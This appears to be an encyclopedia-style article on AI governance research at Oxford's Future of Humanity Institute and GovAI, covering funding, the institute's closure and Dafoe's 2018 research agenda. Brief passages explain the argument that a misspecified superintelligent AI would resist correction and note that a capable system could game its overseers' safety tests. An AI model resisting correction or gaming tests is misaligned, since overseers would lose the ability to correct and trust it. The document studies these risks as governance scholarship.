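# AI governance research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before 2021

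## The institute and the start of its AI governance work

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers to them. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until it closed in 2024. From 2017 it also housed an early academic team working on AI governance. The term refers both to the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and to the study of them. The team started as the Governance of AI Program and became the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018. Both names are shortened to GovAI.

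### From human enhancement to superintelligence

FHI's first funding came from one donor, James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing and making films about the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it went to Bostrom's institute, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The money paid for a handful of people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, who stayed to the end and wrote the institute's closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg calls that history neither unbiased nor complete, and admits in it that the staff sometimes took on less relevant research just to pay the bills. Much of the early work was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving memory or attention,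 partly because the European Union was funding a project on it.

FHI's work on AI grew out of a book that Bostrom began writing in 2009 about the whole range of threats to humanity's survival. The chapter on AI soon outgrew his plan. In January 2011, FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and circulated an early manuscript among the guests. It hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The chapter was published in 2014 as a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

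Its central argument rests on two claims that FHI researchers had also set out in papers. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals have reason to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources and their own continued operation, because these are useful for nearly any goal. If both claims are true, a machine far more capable than people, with a goal its designers had specified slightly wrong, would have both a reason to resist correction and the ability to do so. The designers would therefore have to solve the problem before they switched the machine on. Whether they do depends partly on who they are and how rushed they are, which makes the problem partly political.

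Not everyone at FHI accepted this picture. Eric Drexler, an engineer who had joined in 2011, argued in 2019 that a collection of AI services could supply most of the benefits of superintelligence without any single system that pursues goals of its own. In a 2020 podcast, GovAI researcher Ben Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments for using loosely defined abstractions, such as "optimisation power", and toy thought experiments. According to GovAI's summary, he doubted that these amounted to strong evidence, but he still thought work on AI safety and governance was very valuable.

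The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. Sandberg reports that FHI's income rose sharply after the book, and that AI safety and AI governance became two of the institute's signature subjects.

### The ideas behind the work

GovAI's researchers adopted vocabulary that FHI and its circle had already developed. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The latter includes outcomes that most people would survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

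*Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The usual argument for it starts from the premise that a person's welfare counts equally whenever that person lives. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who would build GovAI, illustrated the argument with figures in a 2017 talk in Boston. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there will be some 10,000 trillion more lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one part in ten trillion would then be worth about a thousand lives in expectation. Dafoe told his audience to treat the numbers only as an aid to thought, and conceded that it is hard to know whether one's own effect is even smaller than that. This is the argument's weak point, because nobody can measure that effect, and the stakes are so large that almost any guess at it yields an enormous number of expected lives.

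Dafoe was speaking at a conference for *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, co-founded the movement. One of his early papers showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude, so a donor who doesn't compare them can easily lose 99 per cent of the good the money might have done. FHI came to choose research topics similarly, looking for neglected questions where a few extra people would make the most difference. Many of FHI's staff and funders belonged to the movement.

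*Transformative AI* is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Dafoe (2018) used this standard in *AI Governance*, his research agenda for the new field. He took it from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the American foundation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that became FHI's largest funder. The standard is based on a system's effects rather than its design. A system need not match people at everything to qualify; one that was superhuman only at, say, cyber-operations or persuasion might be enough.

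Dafoe distinguished AI governance research from *AI safety* research, which addresses the technical problem of how to build AI that does what its makers intend. Governance research concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI, including whether they have the incentives, training and time to do it well.

The time available for testing connects the two. In the Boston talk, Dafoe passed on a conjecture he found plausible, that making an AI system safe is not so hard if its developers can test the finished product at leisure, as drug companies run trials before a release, but nearly impossible if they cannot. Safety would then depend on whether developers have enough time and reason to test, and a developer who fears that a rival will get there first has little of either. This is the problem of *race dynamics*, the pressure on competing firms or states to give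 up safety for speed. The case for slowing the race depends heavily on the conjecture, because slowing it would do little by itself if even unhurried testing failed, and would be less necessary if hurried testing were enough.

The *offence-defence balance*, a term from the study of war, describes how much a technology or piece of knowledge helps attackers compared with defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more. GovAI reported that in their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. In software, for example, a little searching turns up flaws that nobody has fixed yet, but with enough searching the defender can find and fix nearly all of them. AI that only does more of what attackers and defenders already do could therefore help either side.

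### The Strategic AI Research Centre

Funding for AI policy work arrived the year after Bostrom's book. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit in Boston, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Musk responded with $10 million for grants, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Nearly 300 applicants sought grants, and 37 teams won awards worth about $7 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

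The biggest award, $1.5 million, was for a research centre that Bostrom proposed to run jointly with Cambridge. The University of Oxford, in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), gave the sum as £1 million and expected it to make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. The Cambridge partner was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at FHI. He and Bostrom led the joint venture, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

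In the summary that the Future of Life Institute published as *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the applicants undertook to develop policies for governments and industry leaders to enact, with an explicit focus on the long term. They argued that policy for earlier high-impact technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after the technology was in use, and that catastrophic risks had followed. Because safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, they thought the work had to start before anyone knew how to build such a system. They planned to "formulate, analyze, and test" regulation, but the summary does not explain how they could test it on a technology that did not yet exist.

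The centre started slowly and was less purely a policy centre than the proposal suggests. Sandberg (2015) advertised its first three posts that December in a mailing-list notice, *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*. One was for AI policy, one for AI strategy, and one for a technical researcher on the "control problem" of keeping a superintelligent system in check. Applications closed in January 2016, which probably explains why some accounts date the centre to 2015 and others to 2016.

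By September 2016 the researchers had three papers to report. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) lists them along with workshops and unfinished projects. Bostrom had written on whether AI developers should work in the open. Ord had drafted a study of lessons from the atomic bomb, which GovAI published in 2022. Armstrong and a colleague had written a technical paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, which drew by far the most press. Workshops in Oxford dealt with international governance, surveillance and the classification of risks. None of the papers set out a policy ready for a government to enact. In remarks that the Future of Life Institute added to Kumar's page in 2018, Jade Leung, a GovAI researcher, said that the group still had no "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term", given how uncertain the problem was. Three years after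 the award, the researchers were still working out which questions to ask, which may well have been the right order of work but was not what the applicants had offered.

In the *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy's staff judged that the grant round would have gone ahead without the foundation's money. They also thought it unlikely that they would have wanted to fund the six policy and strategy projects directly, though they held this view with low confidence after only a brief review. They did not name the six projects. Within about a year, the foundation made FHI a far larger grant.

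### From Yale to Oxford

The centre's most lasting contribution was probably its help in starting a "Global Politics of AI" research group, which appeared near the bottom of Kumar's list of unfinished projects. Carrick Flynn, a Yale Law School graduate who had first come to FHI as a volunteer doing office work, was helping Dafoe set up the group. It started in 2016 at Yale, where Dafoe was then an assistant professor.

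Dafoe had made his name studying the causes of war and peace, including reputation and honour as motives for fighting, and an argument about war led him to AI. Most wars are small, but the few very large ones cause most of the deaths, so a scholar who wants to reduce deaths should study great-power war even if another one looks improbable. Dafoe reasoned about advanced AI in the same way. He could also point to a survey he had worked on, in which AI researchers gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that machines would outdo people at every task within the next decade or two, and the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad result, such as extinction. Dafoe later cautioned that such forecasts are not especially reliable, since AI researchers are not expert forecasters. Still, he thought these odds high enough to justify a serious effort, which hardly anyone was making. He told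 the Boston audience that AI strategy, his name at the time for AI governance, stood where AI safety had stood two years before, when only a handful of people worked on it full time.

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Yale $299,320 for this research. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* (2017) states that the money was for two full-time assistants, travel, conferences, and the salary and moving costs for a year in which Dafoe would do part of the work at FHI. The Governance of AI Program opened in Oxford the same year. According to Sandberg, FHI wanted the program because even a complete technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, since someone would still have to make sure developers used it.

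Accounts of the programme's origins differ. In *Governing AI* (2018), the Future of Life Institute says the programme grew out of the centre it had funded, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. GovAI names the Yale group and the 2017 Oxford programme as its forerunners and doesn't mention the centre. Flynn's work for Dafoe makes the two accounts compatible, though each organisation describes only the part of the history in which it did more.

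GovAI changed its name in 2018 to signal how much it had grown and how much more it meant to grow, and it now dates its founding from that year. It was small, with five full-time researchers in 2018 and a network of affiliates at Yale, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. In 2019 it had seven researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators, and more than 250 people applied for a new summer fellowship that accepted five. By 2020, according to GovAI's count, it had nine researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. Sandberg remembers it as the largest team at FHI, which peaked at around 40 staff.

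The number of publications grew faster, from nine academic papers in 2019 to 15 in 2020, but it is a looser measure. At least four papers for a February 2020 conference appear in both years' lists. The 2020 list also includes a study of women's suffrage and peace between democracies, and a report led by OpenAI staff, with nine GovAI researchers or affiliates among its 59 authors.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Sandberg blames the move on the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucracy. The group's own announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, attributed it to the university's refusal to let Dafoe combine a senior job at DeepMind with his Oxford post.

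## Open Philanthropy's grants and what they paid for

Open Philanthropy's first grant to FHI was small and supported work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, not AI. It paid for FHI to hire Piers Millett for that work. Good Ventures, the foundation's partner, dates the grant to September 2016. Much larger grants followed, along with separate ones for Dafoe's work.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
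|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | FHI | $115,652 | Hiring Millett |
| March 2017 | FHI | £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) | £1 million for reserves, the rest mainly for junior staff |
| July 2017 | Yale | $299,320 | Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI |
| 2018 | University of Oxford | £323,646 ($429,770) | The same research, at FHI |
| July 2018 | FHI | Up to £13,428,434 ($12,250,810 committed) | Three years of work on AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |
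| February 2020 | FHI | $939,263 | Doctoral positions |
| May 2020 | FHI | £1,298,023 ($1,586,224) | Research Scholars Programme |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | Visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc |
| 2021 | FHI | $3,121,861 | Research Scholars Programme, over two years |

Two later grants, for a survey of economists and for administration, bring the total Open Philanthropy lists for FHI to $20,439,235. This excludes the grants for Dafoe's research and for GovAI, because the foundation recorded them under other recipients.

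### Why the published totals differ

Most accounts of the 2018 award give its maximum value. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* announced "up to" £13.3 million, with £6 million up front and the rest dependent on hiring. Sandberg's history gives £13.3 million without mentioning that condition. An earlier record from Good Ventures lists a maximum of £13,328,434, with about $12.07 million committed. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, last revised in January 2021, lists a maximum £100,000 higher and a commitment $184,000 higher.

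The maximum was set in pounds and the commitment in dollars, so the two figures look closer than they are. At the exchange rates the foundation used for other grants to Oxford between 2017 and 2020, the £13.4 million maximum was worth between $16.4 million and $17.8 million. The foundation had therefore committed roughly 70 to 75 per cent of it.

No published total shows how much of Open Philanthropy's money went to AI governance. Late in 2020, Luke Muehlhauser estimated in its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that AI governance made up more than 90 per cent of the grants to Dafoe and GovAI and less than 35 per cent of the general grants to FHI, but he called these numbers "just guesses". The grants to Dafoe and GovAI total about $1.2 million, and the general grants, including the money for students and scholars, total about $16.8 million. If he guessed right, Open Philanthropy had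 promised between $1 million and $7 million for AI governance work at FHI by the end of 2020. The work received less than was promised because FHI could not spend all of its grants.

### The funder's case and its doubts

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant for the foundation, based much of the case for it on Bostrom. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), he considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis so far of the risks from advanced AI, and hoped the money would increase Bostrom's output. He also valued the researchers' breadth, their "values aligned with effective altruism" and their technical collaboration with DeepMind. The foundation knew of no other group with a comparable record on these questions, and FHI could use the money immediately.

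The foundation published its doubts alongside its case for funding FHI. Junior researchers seemed to get little attention from a senior scientist, and might have chosen better projects with more guidance. Much of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose own research already had funding and who gave junior staff little of his time, so extra money might achieve much less per pound than earlier money had. This weakened part of the case, because a grant could raise Bostrom's output only indirectly, for example by relieving him of other work. FHI also had little experience of policy analysis or advocacy, and its limited skill in machine learning and biotechnology might damage its credibility or cause it to miss important points.

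The 2018 award partly fixed the lack of supervision by paying for teams with their own leaders. Dafoe ran GovAI, and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt ran the Research Scholars Programme, which gave early-career researchers two years at FHI. GovAI survived after leaving Oxford, which suggests that, unlike the institute's management, it did not depend on Bostrom's daily attention. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. Ough reports that his resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI "somewhat failed" to reorganise itself as it grew.

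Technical skill improved more clearly. After a period at FHI, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Owain Evans and two research scholars built a test of whether models answer truthfully, which Ough says major developers still use. Both advances were in technical safety. Policy experience came more slowly, and in 2018 GovAI's Jade Leung was still reporting a lack of concrete recommendations for the near term.

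Muehlhauser saw that uncertainty as a reason to fund GovAI. He argued that Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether a policy would help or harm. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favouring developers in countries with lower safety standards. He used the example of a $1 million grant to show how such "sign uncertainty" lowers expected value. If the grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units. Adding a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm reduces that to 20. Open Philanthropy therefore paid GovAI to research which goals were worth pursuing and to bring talented people into the field. This is a good argument for doing research before advocacy, provided the research can settle such questions before governments have to act.

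### What the money changed

Before Open Philanthropy began funding FHI, most of the institute's money came from the Oxford Martin School, part of the university. By Sandberg's count, the school supplied 60 per cent of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied 20 per cent each. The sums he lists for the three total a little over £4 million, less than a third of the 2018 ceiling. His percentages appear to omit the research grants that began in 2015, including €2 million from the European Research Council for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty.

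Some of this money was for research on a specified subject. Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers who all relied on the same few catastrophe models were creating a shared risk. FHI spent years on the question and produced a scoring system in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit. He also quotes an FHI insider's online complaint that the shortage of unrestricted money forced the institute to "chase academic funding pots". The insider feared that private donors would then take the less relevant work as a reason not to give.

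Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant raised FHI's unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. FHI was taking in and spending about £1 million a year, and most of its income came from academic grants that arrived at irregular intervals. Open Philanthropy explained that the larger reserves would let FHI offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

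Sandberg describes the foundation's later money as unrestricted too, and says it let staff start their own subgroups. "Unrestricted" fits the 2018 award only loosely, because the foundation specified the areas of work and made more than half of the maximum amount conditional on FHI hiring people.

### Unspent money, the freeze and the closure

Sandberg writes that a large part of the 2018 award remained unspent, though he gives no figure, because FHI had to hire through Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had little administrative capacity for it and then stopped most hiring. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

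The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. Ough writes that hiring stopped late that year and that FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions. An exception may explain how the Research Scholars Programme received $3.1 million through the university in 2021. The 2018 award had covered the programme's costs only until 2021, so the programme probably needed new money even while other funds went unspent.

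Other grants bypassed the university. The 2020 grant to GovAI went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*, and the $400,000 for FHI's administration went through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. The foundation does not explain why, but this presumably spared FHI some of the faculty's procedures. At least one offer of funding fell through. Jan Kulveit, who had led a Covid-19 forecasting project at FHI, found a donor willing to pay for worldwide forecasts, but accepting the money proved too difficult for the university, partly because he would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

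Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that the faculty meant the freeze and related measures to throttle FHI's work. The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said was poorly received. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty's complaints included trips without risk assessments and a guest's SIM card that FHI forgot to cancel. Sandberg accepts that the institute put too little effort into university politics.

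The faculty's account is missing because its chair declined to comment. The Global Priorities Institute, which is more conventionally academic but also works on big-picture questions, survived in the same faculty. That counts against the idea that the philosophers simply objected to the subject. FHI had also outgrown the faculty, and most of its employees were not philosophers.

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence and used a slur. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. According to Ough, it refused in the meantime to discuss FHI's future with the staff because that was a matter for the director, Bostrom, whom it had barred from doing any FHI work. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2017 about how much of FHI's research depended on Bostrom,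 and the suspension showed that the institute also needed him to negotiate for its survival.

Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Oxford said that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. Bostrom told Ough that the university cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and denied that the email had played any part. Both sides describe an institute that the faculty could not or would not administer, and they disagree mainly about who was at fault.

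### Dependence on one funder

By July 2022 FHI had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. Funding for AI governance alone was probably more evenly split among funders. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) lists a recommended grant of $276,000 to Dafoe while he was at Yale, almost as much as Open Philanthropy gave him during his time there.

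A funder that chooses researchers partly because they share its values is less likely to notice mistakes in those values, and researchers with few other sources of income have a reason not to point them out. Open Philanthropy and FHI had close ties. Beckstead, who assessed FHI for a grant in 2017, had co-written work on technological risk with Bostrom, Ord and others in 2014. A "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" reviewed the 2020 requests and set the amounts by combining its members' judgments, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. The magazine that published Ough's account of FHI's closure discloses that it too receives money from Open Philanthropy.

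The realistic alternative to Open Philanthropy's grants was often no money, or money for a different subject. Open Philanthropy surveyed groups working on global catastrophic risks in general and found that FHI was one of the two largest, with a budget of only about $1.1 million a year. Muehlhauser acknowledged that few people in AI governance shared the foundation's focus on transformative AI, and said it would fund useful work whether or not the researchers shared that focus. By then its grantees included Stanford, the World Economic Forum and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. The foundation had also published its doubts about FHI, although FHI's staff reviewed the text first.

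This is a good defence of the grants, but it does not remove the worry. Funding different views at Stanford did not give anyone at FHI a second source of income. Garfinkel's criticism of the classic arguments about AI risk shows that staff could disagree in public, but he still thought the work was very valuable, and the funding depended most on that belief. No published account describes Open Philanthropy dictating a conclusion, but it had little need to if it chose people who already agreed with it on the essentials.

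GovAI continued to depend on Open Philanthropy after leaving Oxford. Its first grant from the foundation after 2020 was $2,537,600 over two years, paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism. Another $2.8 million followed in June 2025, a month after a separate grant, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. In March 2025 the foundation also resumed funding at Oxford, recommending £4,251,555 over four years for a technical AI governance programme, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. The money went to an initiative at the Oxford Martin School, which had funded FHI in its first years.

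## The 2018 research agenda

Open Philanthropy paid GovAI largely to work out which goals in AI policy were worth pursuing. The group's fullest plan for doing so was the research agenda that Dafoe drafted in July 2017 and released as version 1.0 in August 2018. It is 53 pages long and consists mostly of questions. In a May 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he called it a "research landscape document" that was still in the works. GovAI later described it as the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the field. But Dafoe warned in the preface that the text was neither short nor comprehensive, that it covered topics beyond his expertise, and that readers shouldn't expect strong advice on what to work on first.

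### The problem and the scenario

Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions to ensure, as far as possible, that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. By "advanced" he meant systems much more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. The next year, in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) separated this normative sense of governance, which includes a goal, from a descriptive one, which covers the processes people use to make and carry out decisions about AI, good or bad. A study of how a city's police use face recognition would fit the descriptive sense, but it would fit the agenda only if it also improved understanding of more powerful systems.

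To show why the work was urgent, Dafoe described a hypothetical case in which, a year later, a leading AI laboratory concludes that profound progress is near. With a big push, it expects to reach superhuman ability within 6 to 24 months in strategically important fields, which might include cyber-operations, persuasion, lie detection or AI research itself. The laboratory does not know which ability will come first, how several small advances might combine into a large one, or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Someone must still decide how to deploy the system and who should oversee it.

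The short notice matters most because governments typically need years to negotiate a treaty or set up a competent regulator. In this scenario, they would have to rely mainly on institutions and expertise that already existed.

### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe sorted the research into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a new city. The *technical landscape* corresponds to the engineering constraints, such as the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* corresponds to the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city. *Ideal governance* corresponds to the master plan they might agree on.

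A basic technical question is whether AI will improve gradually or in jumps. Jumps are likely if progress depends on several inputs that cannot replace one another. Dafoe illustrated this with the formula f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs. Suppose X is algorithms, Y is computing power and Z is data. If Y and Z are both 1 and X is 0, progress is 0, and more computing power changes nothing. A discovery that raises X to 1 then raises progress to 1 at once, without warning to anyone who had watched only the results.

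Dafoe also asked how much performance improves with more training time, data and computing power, and whether outsiders will be able to observe that a system is safe. Any agreement that relies on inspections would depend on the answer to that last question. He wanted researchers to make forecasts that could be shown to be wrong. In an appendix, he wrote that a good indicator of an important event should nearly always appear when the event is happening or close, and almost never otherwise. He also advised forecasters to include some events they consider about 50 per cent likely, because they learn little when something they thought almost impossible fails to happen.

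In the political cluster, Dafoe asked whether surveillance, persuasion and robotics would make totalitarian states more durable, and when a government would take control of AI research or close it to outsiders. He also asked whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead, a question FHI researchers had already explored in a mathematical model.

Dafoe also asked what might serve as AI's "Sputnik moment". American intelligence agencies were well aware of Soviet progress before the satellite's launch in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not significant. But within months, public alarm changed American technology policy and led to the creation of the agency now called DARPA. Dafoe used the episode to argue that public opinion can push a government into a race its leaders did not want.

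Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in the agenda and among people working on AI governance. Its questions include which values people from different cultures could agree on, and what rules could protect a powerful AI institution from both totalitarian capture and a tyranny of the majority. He thought some of this work could have immediate uses. Companies and countries may be more willing to promise to share future wealth from AI before they know who will gain it. The windfall clause, a later GovAI proposal, relies on the same reasoning.

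### Four catastrophes as externalities

Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk. The first is *robust totalitarianism*. Lie detection, cheap sensors and social manipulation could help rulers find and break up opposition, and autonomous weapons could remove an old check on dictators, their need for soldiers willing to obey them. The second is *great-power war*, possibly nuclear. A state might attack early for fear that AI would soon give a rival a decisive advantage, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.

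The third source is *superhuman systems that do not share human values*, which could lead to extinction. The fourth, which Dafoe called *value erosion*, is a slower process in which competition repeatedly forces people, firms and states to choose between what they ultimately care about and what keeps them competitive. Those who choose competitiveness gain wealth and power, while the others lose influence over what happens next. Value erosion could happen even if the world avoided the other three.

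He treated all four as negative externalities, an economist's term for harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. Suppose that releasing a system early earns a company 10 units of profit but carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing the world 10,000 units. If the company would bear only 100 of those units, its expected loss is 1 unit, so it gains by going ahead, even though the expected loss for the world as a whole is 100 units. The company could make this choice without malice or miscalculation.

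Governments can correct ordinary externalities with tools such as taxes and lawsuits. Dafoe argued that externalities from AI would be much harder to manage, because the harm may be extreme, hard to predict, and spread across borders and generations. Lawsuits would fail in some of these cases, since people not yet born cannot sue and no one could collect damages after human extinction.

The idea fits the case of a developer who puts the whole world at risk better than it fits totalitarianism. A dictator who uses AI to crush opponents harms them on purpose, so an agreement that makes developers pay for side effects would do little to stop him.

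Competition does not always make people less careful. Many parents will pay extra for a safer car seat, so manufacturers compete to offer one. When a reader raised this kind of objection, Dafoe answered that the danger lies in the aspects of safety that do not help a developer win. He added that a race can be wasteful even when the competitors bear all the risk themselves. In an auction where everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize, people rationally spend a great deal to keep up. Each bidder who improves their own chance reduces everyone else's, so together they spend too much trying to win.

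### Whether good institutions would be enough

Dafoe concluded from the externality argument that building the right institutions, including norms and political arrangements, is "plausibly close to a ..." for dealing with the four risks. He thought that without them, getting through the transition safely might take a "technical miracle."

The claim that the right institutions would be sufficient could easily become true by definition, because any institution that failed could be called the wrong one. Testing the claim requires describing the institutions without mentioning their success, for example as an international agency that sets safety standards and inspects laboratories. Whether that agency would be enough depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Dafoe himself described the range of opinion on this.

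At the easy end, preventing a catastrophe adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a system. Most developers would probably pay that under ordinary law, so new institutions would hardly be necessary. If safety adds 10 to 100 per cent, the result depends on incentives. Companies might behave well anyway, or start to after a few accidents led to lawsuits and regulation. Humanity might also muddle through, as it has so far with nuclear weapons. But Dafoe conjectured in his Boston talk that safety depends on unhurried testing, which developers rushing for profit or power might skip. Good institutions could be decisive in that case.

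In the hardest cases, safety costs more than the rest of the project, and building a safe superintelligence is like landing on the Moon without a test launch. Standards and inspections would not be enough, and the agency would need the power to stop the work until someone solved the technical problem. Dafoe's list of opinions on how hard safety is also includes "We don't know".

In the agenda's section on races, Dafoe suggested that a high degree of caution before deployment might be close to necessary and sufficient for safety. But in the section on technical safety, he listed as one of the field's important insights that tests may not be enough, because a capable system could model its overseers and game the tests. A careful laboratory with plenty of time could therefore run every test it knew and still release a dangerous system.

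Stronger institutions would be more useful against a race but also more dangerous in the wrong hands, and they might bring about the first of the four catastrophes. Dafoe accepted that safety might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with the ability to shut them down. He described four possible international agencies of increasing strength. The weakest would only set standards, and the next would also rule on violations and authorise sanctions. The third could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would have a worldwide monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

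The argument supports a weaker claim than Dafoe's. Good institutions are very probably necessary to prevent AI-enabled tyranny and war, which are inherently political dangers. They are necessary to prevent harm from misaligned AI only if making AI safe requires sacrifices, and sufficient only if making it safe is not too hard.

### Policy desiderata for superintelligent AI

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) tried to describe the right institutions without first settling what people ought to want. They had been working on the paper since 2016. They assumed that superintelligence might arrive this century, without arguing that it would, and asked what would follow for policy.

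They called their method a "vector field" because it gives directions of change and leaves the starting points to the reader. Let X be the weight that a person gives to some aim today, such as economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. The method is to find the weight, f_Y(X), that the same person should give to that aim in those circumstances. If f_Y(X) is greater than X for every value of X, then people of very different politics can agree on the direction, even though they still disagree about how much equality is right.

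One such circumstance is enormous growth. If the world economy became 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of its output would be enough to pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. Someone who rejects a basic income today because of its cost would have much less reason to reject it then. Bostrom and colleagues argued that whether the wealthy gave anything at all would then matter more than whether they gave 1 per cent or 10. They called this willingness to give a little "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

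Their argument about fairness starts from the same externality as the agenda. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of someone else's superintelligence, so they argue that she should also share the benefits if it goes well. Ordinary compensation afterwards would not help her if she had been killed.

The paper lists 12 of these desiderata under the headings of efficiency, allocation, population and process. The population desiderata concern digital minds, which might be able to copy themselves. If each copy had a vote, a faction could win elections by making more copies of its members. A democracy would then have to deny the vote to some persons, restrict copying, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

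The desiderata often conflict. Bostrom and colleagues wanted fast progress, partly so that people now alive would live to enjoy it, but they also wanted AI to be developed cautiously. They wanted power to remain fairly widely spread, but also wanted someone to be able to impose intensive worldwide surveillance if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. Because they did not say how to weigh the desiderata, their list cannot settle a choice between two policies that satisfy different parts of it. They said that the list was incomplete and that someone would still have to turn it into concrete policies. *Notes on policy desiderata for superintelligent AI*, written by a reader of the paper, expresses uncertainty about the paper's goal and about how many key desiderata it had identified.

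### Misuse, accidents and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made a version of the externality argument in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on the national-security site Lawfare. Analysts at the time usually divided the risks of AI into misuse, such as a criminal using a faked recording in a phishing attack, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misunderstanding its surroundings and hitting something. In both cases the analyst looks at the last step before the harm and at the person or machine that could have acted differently.

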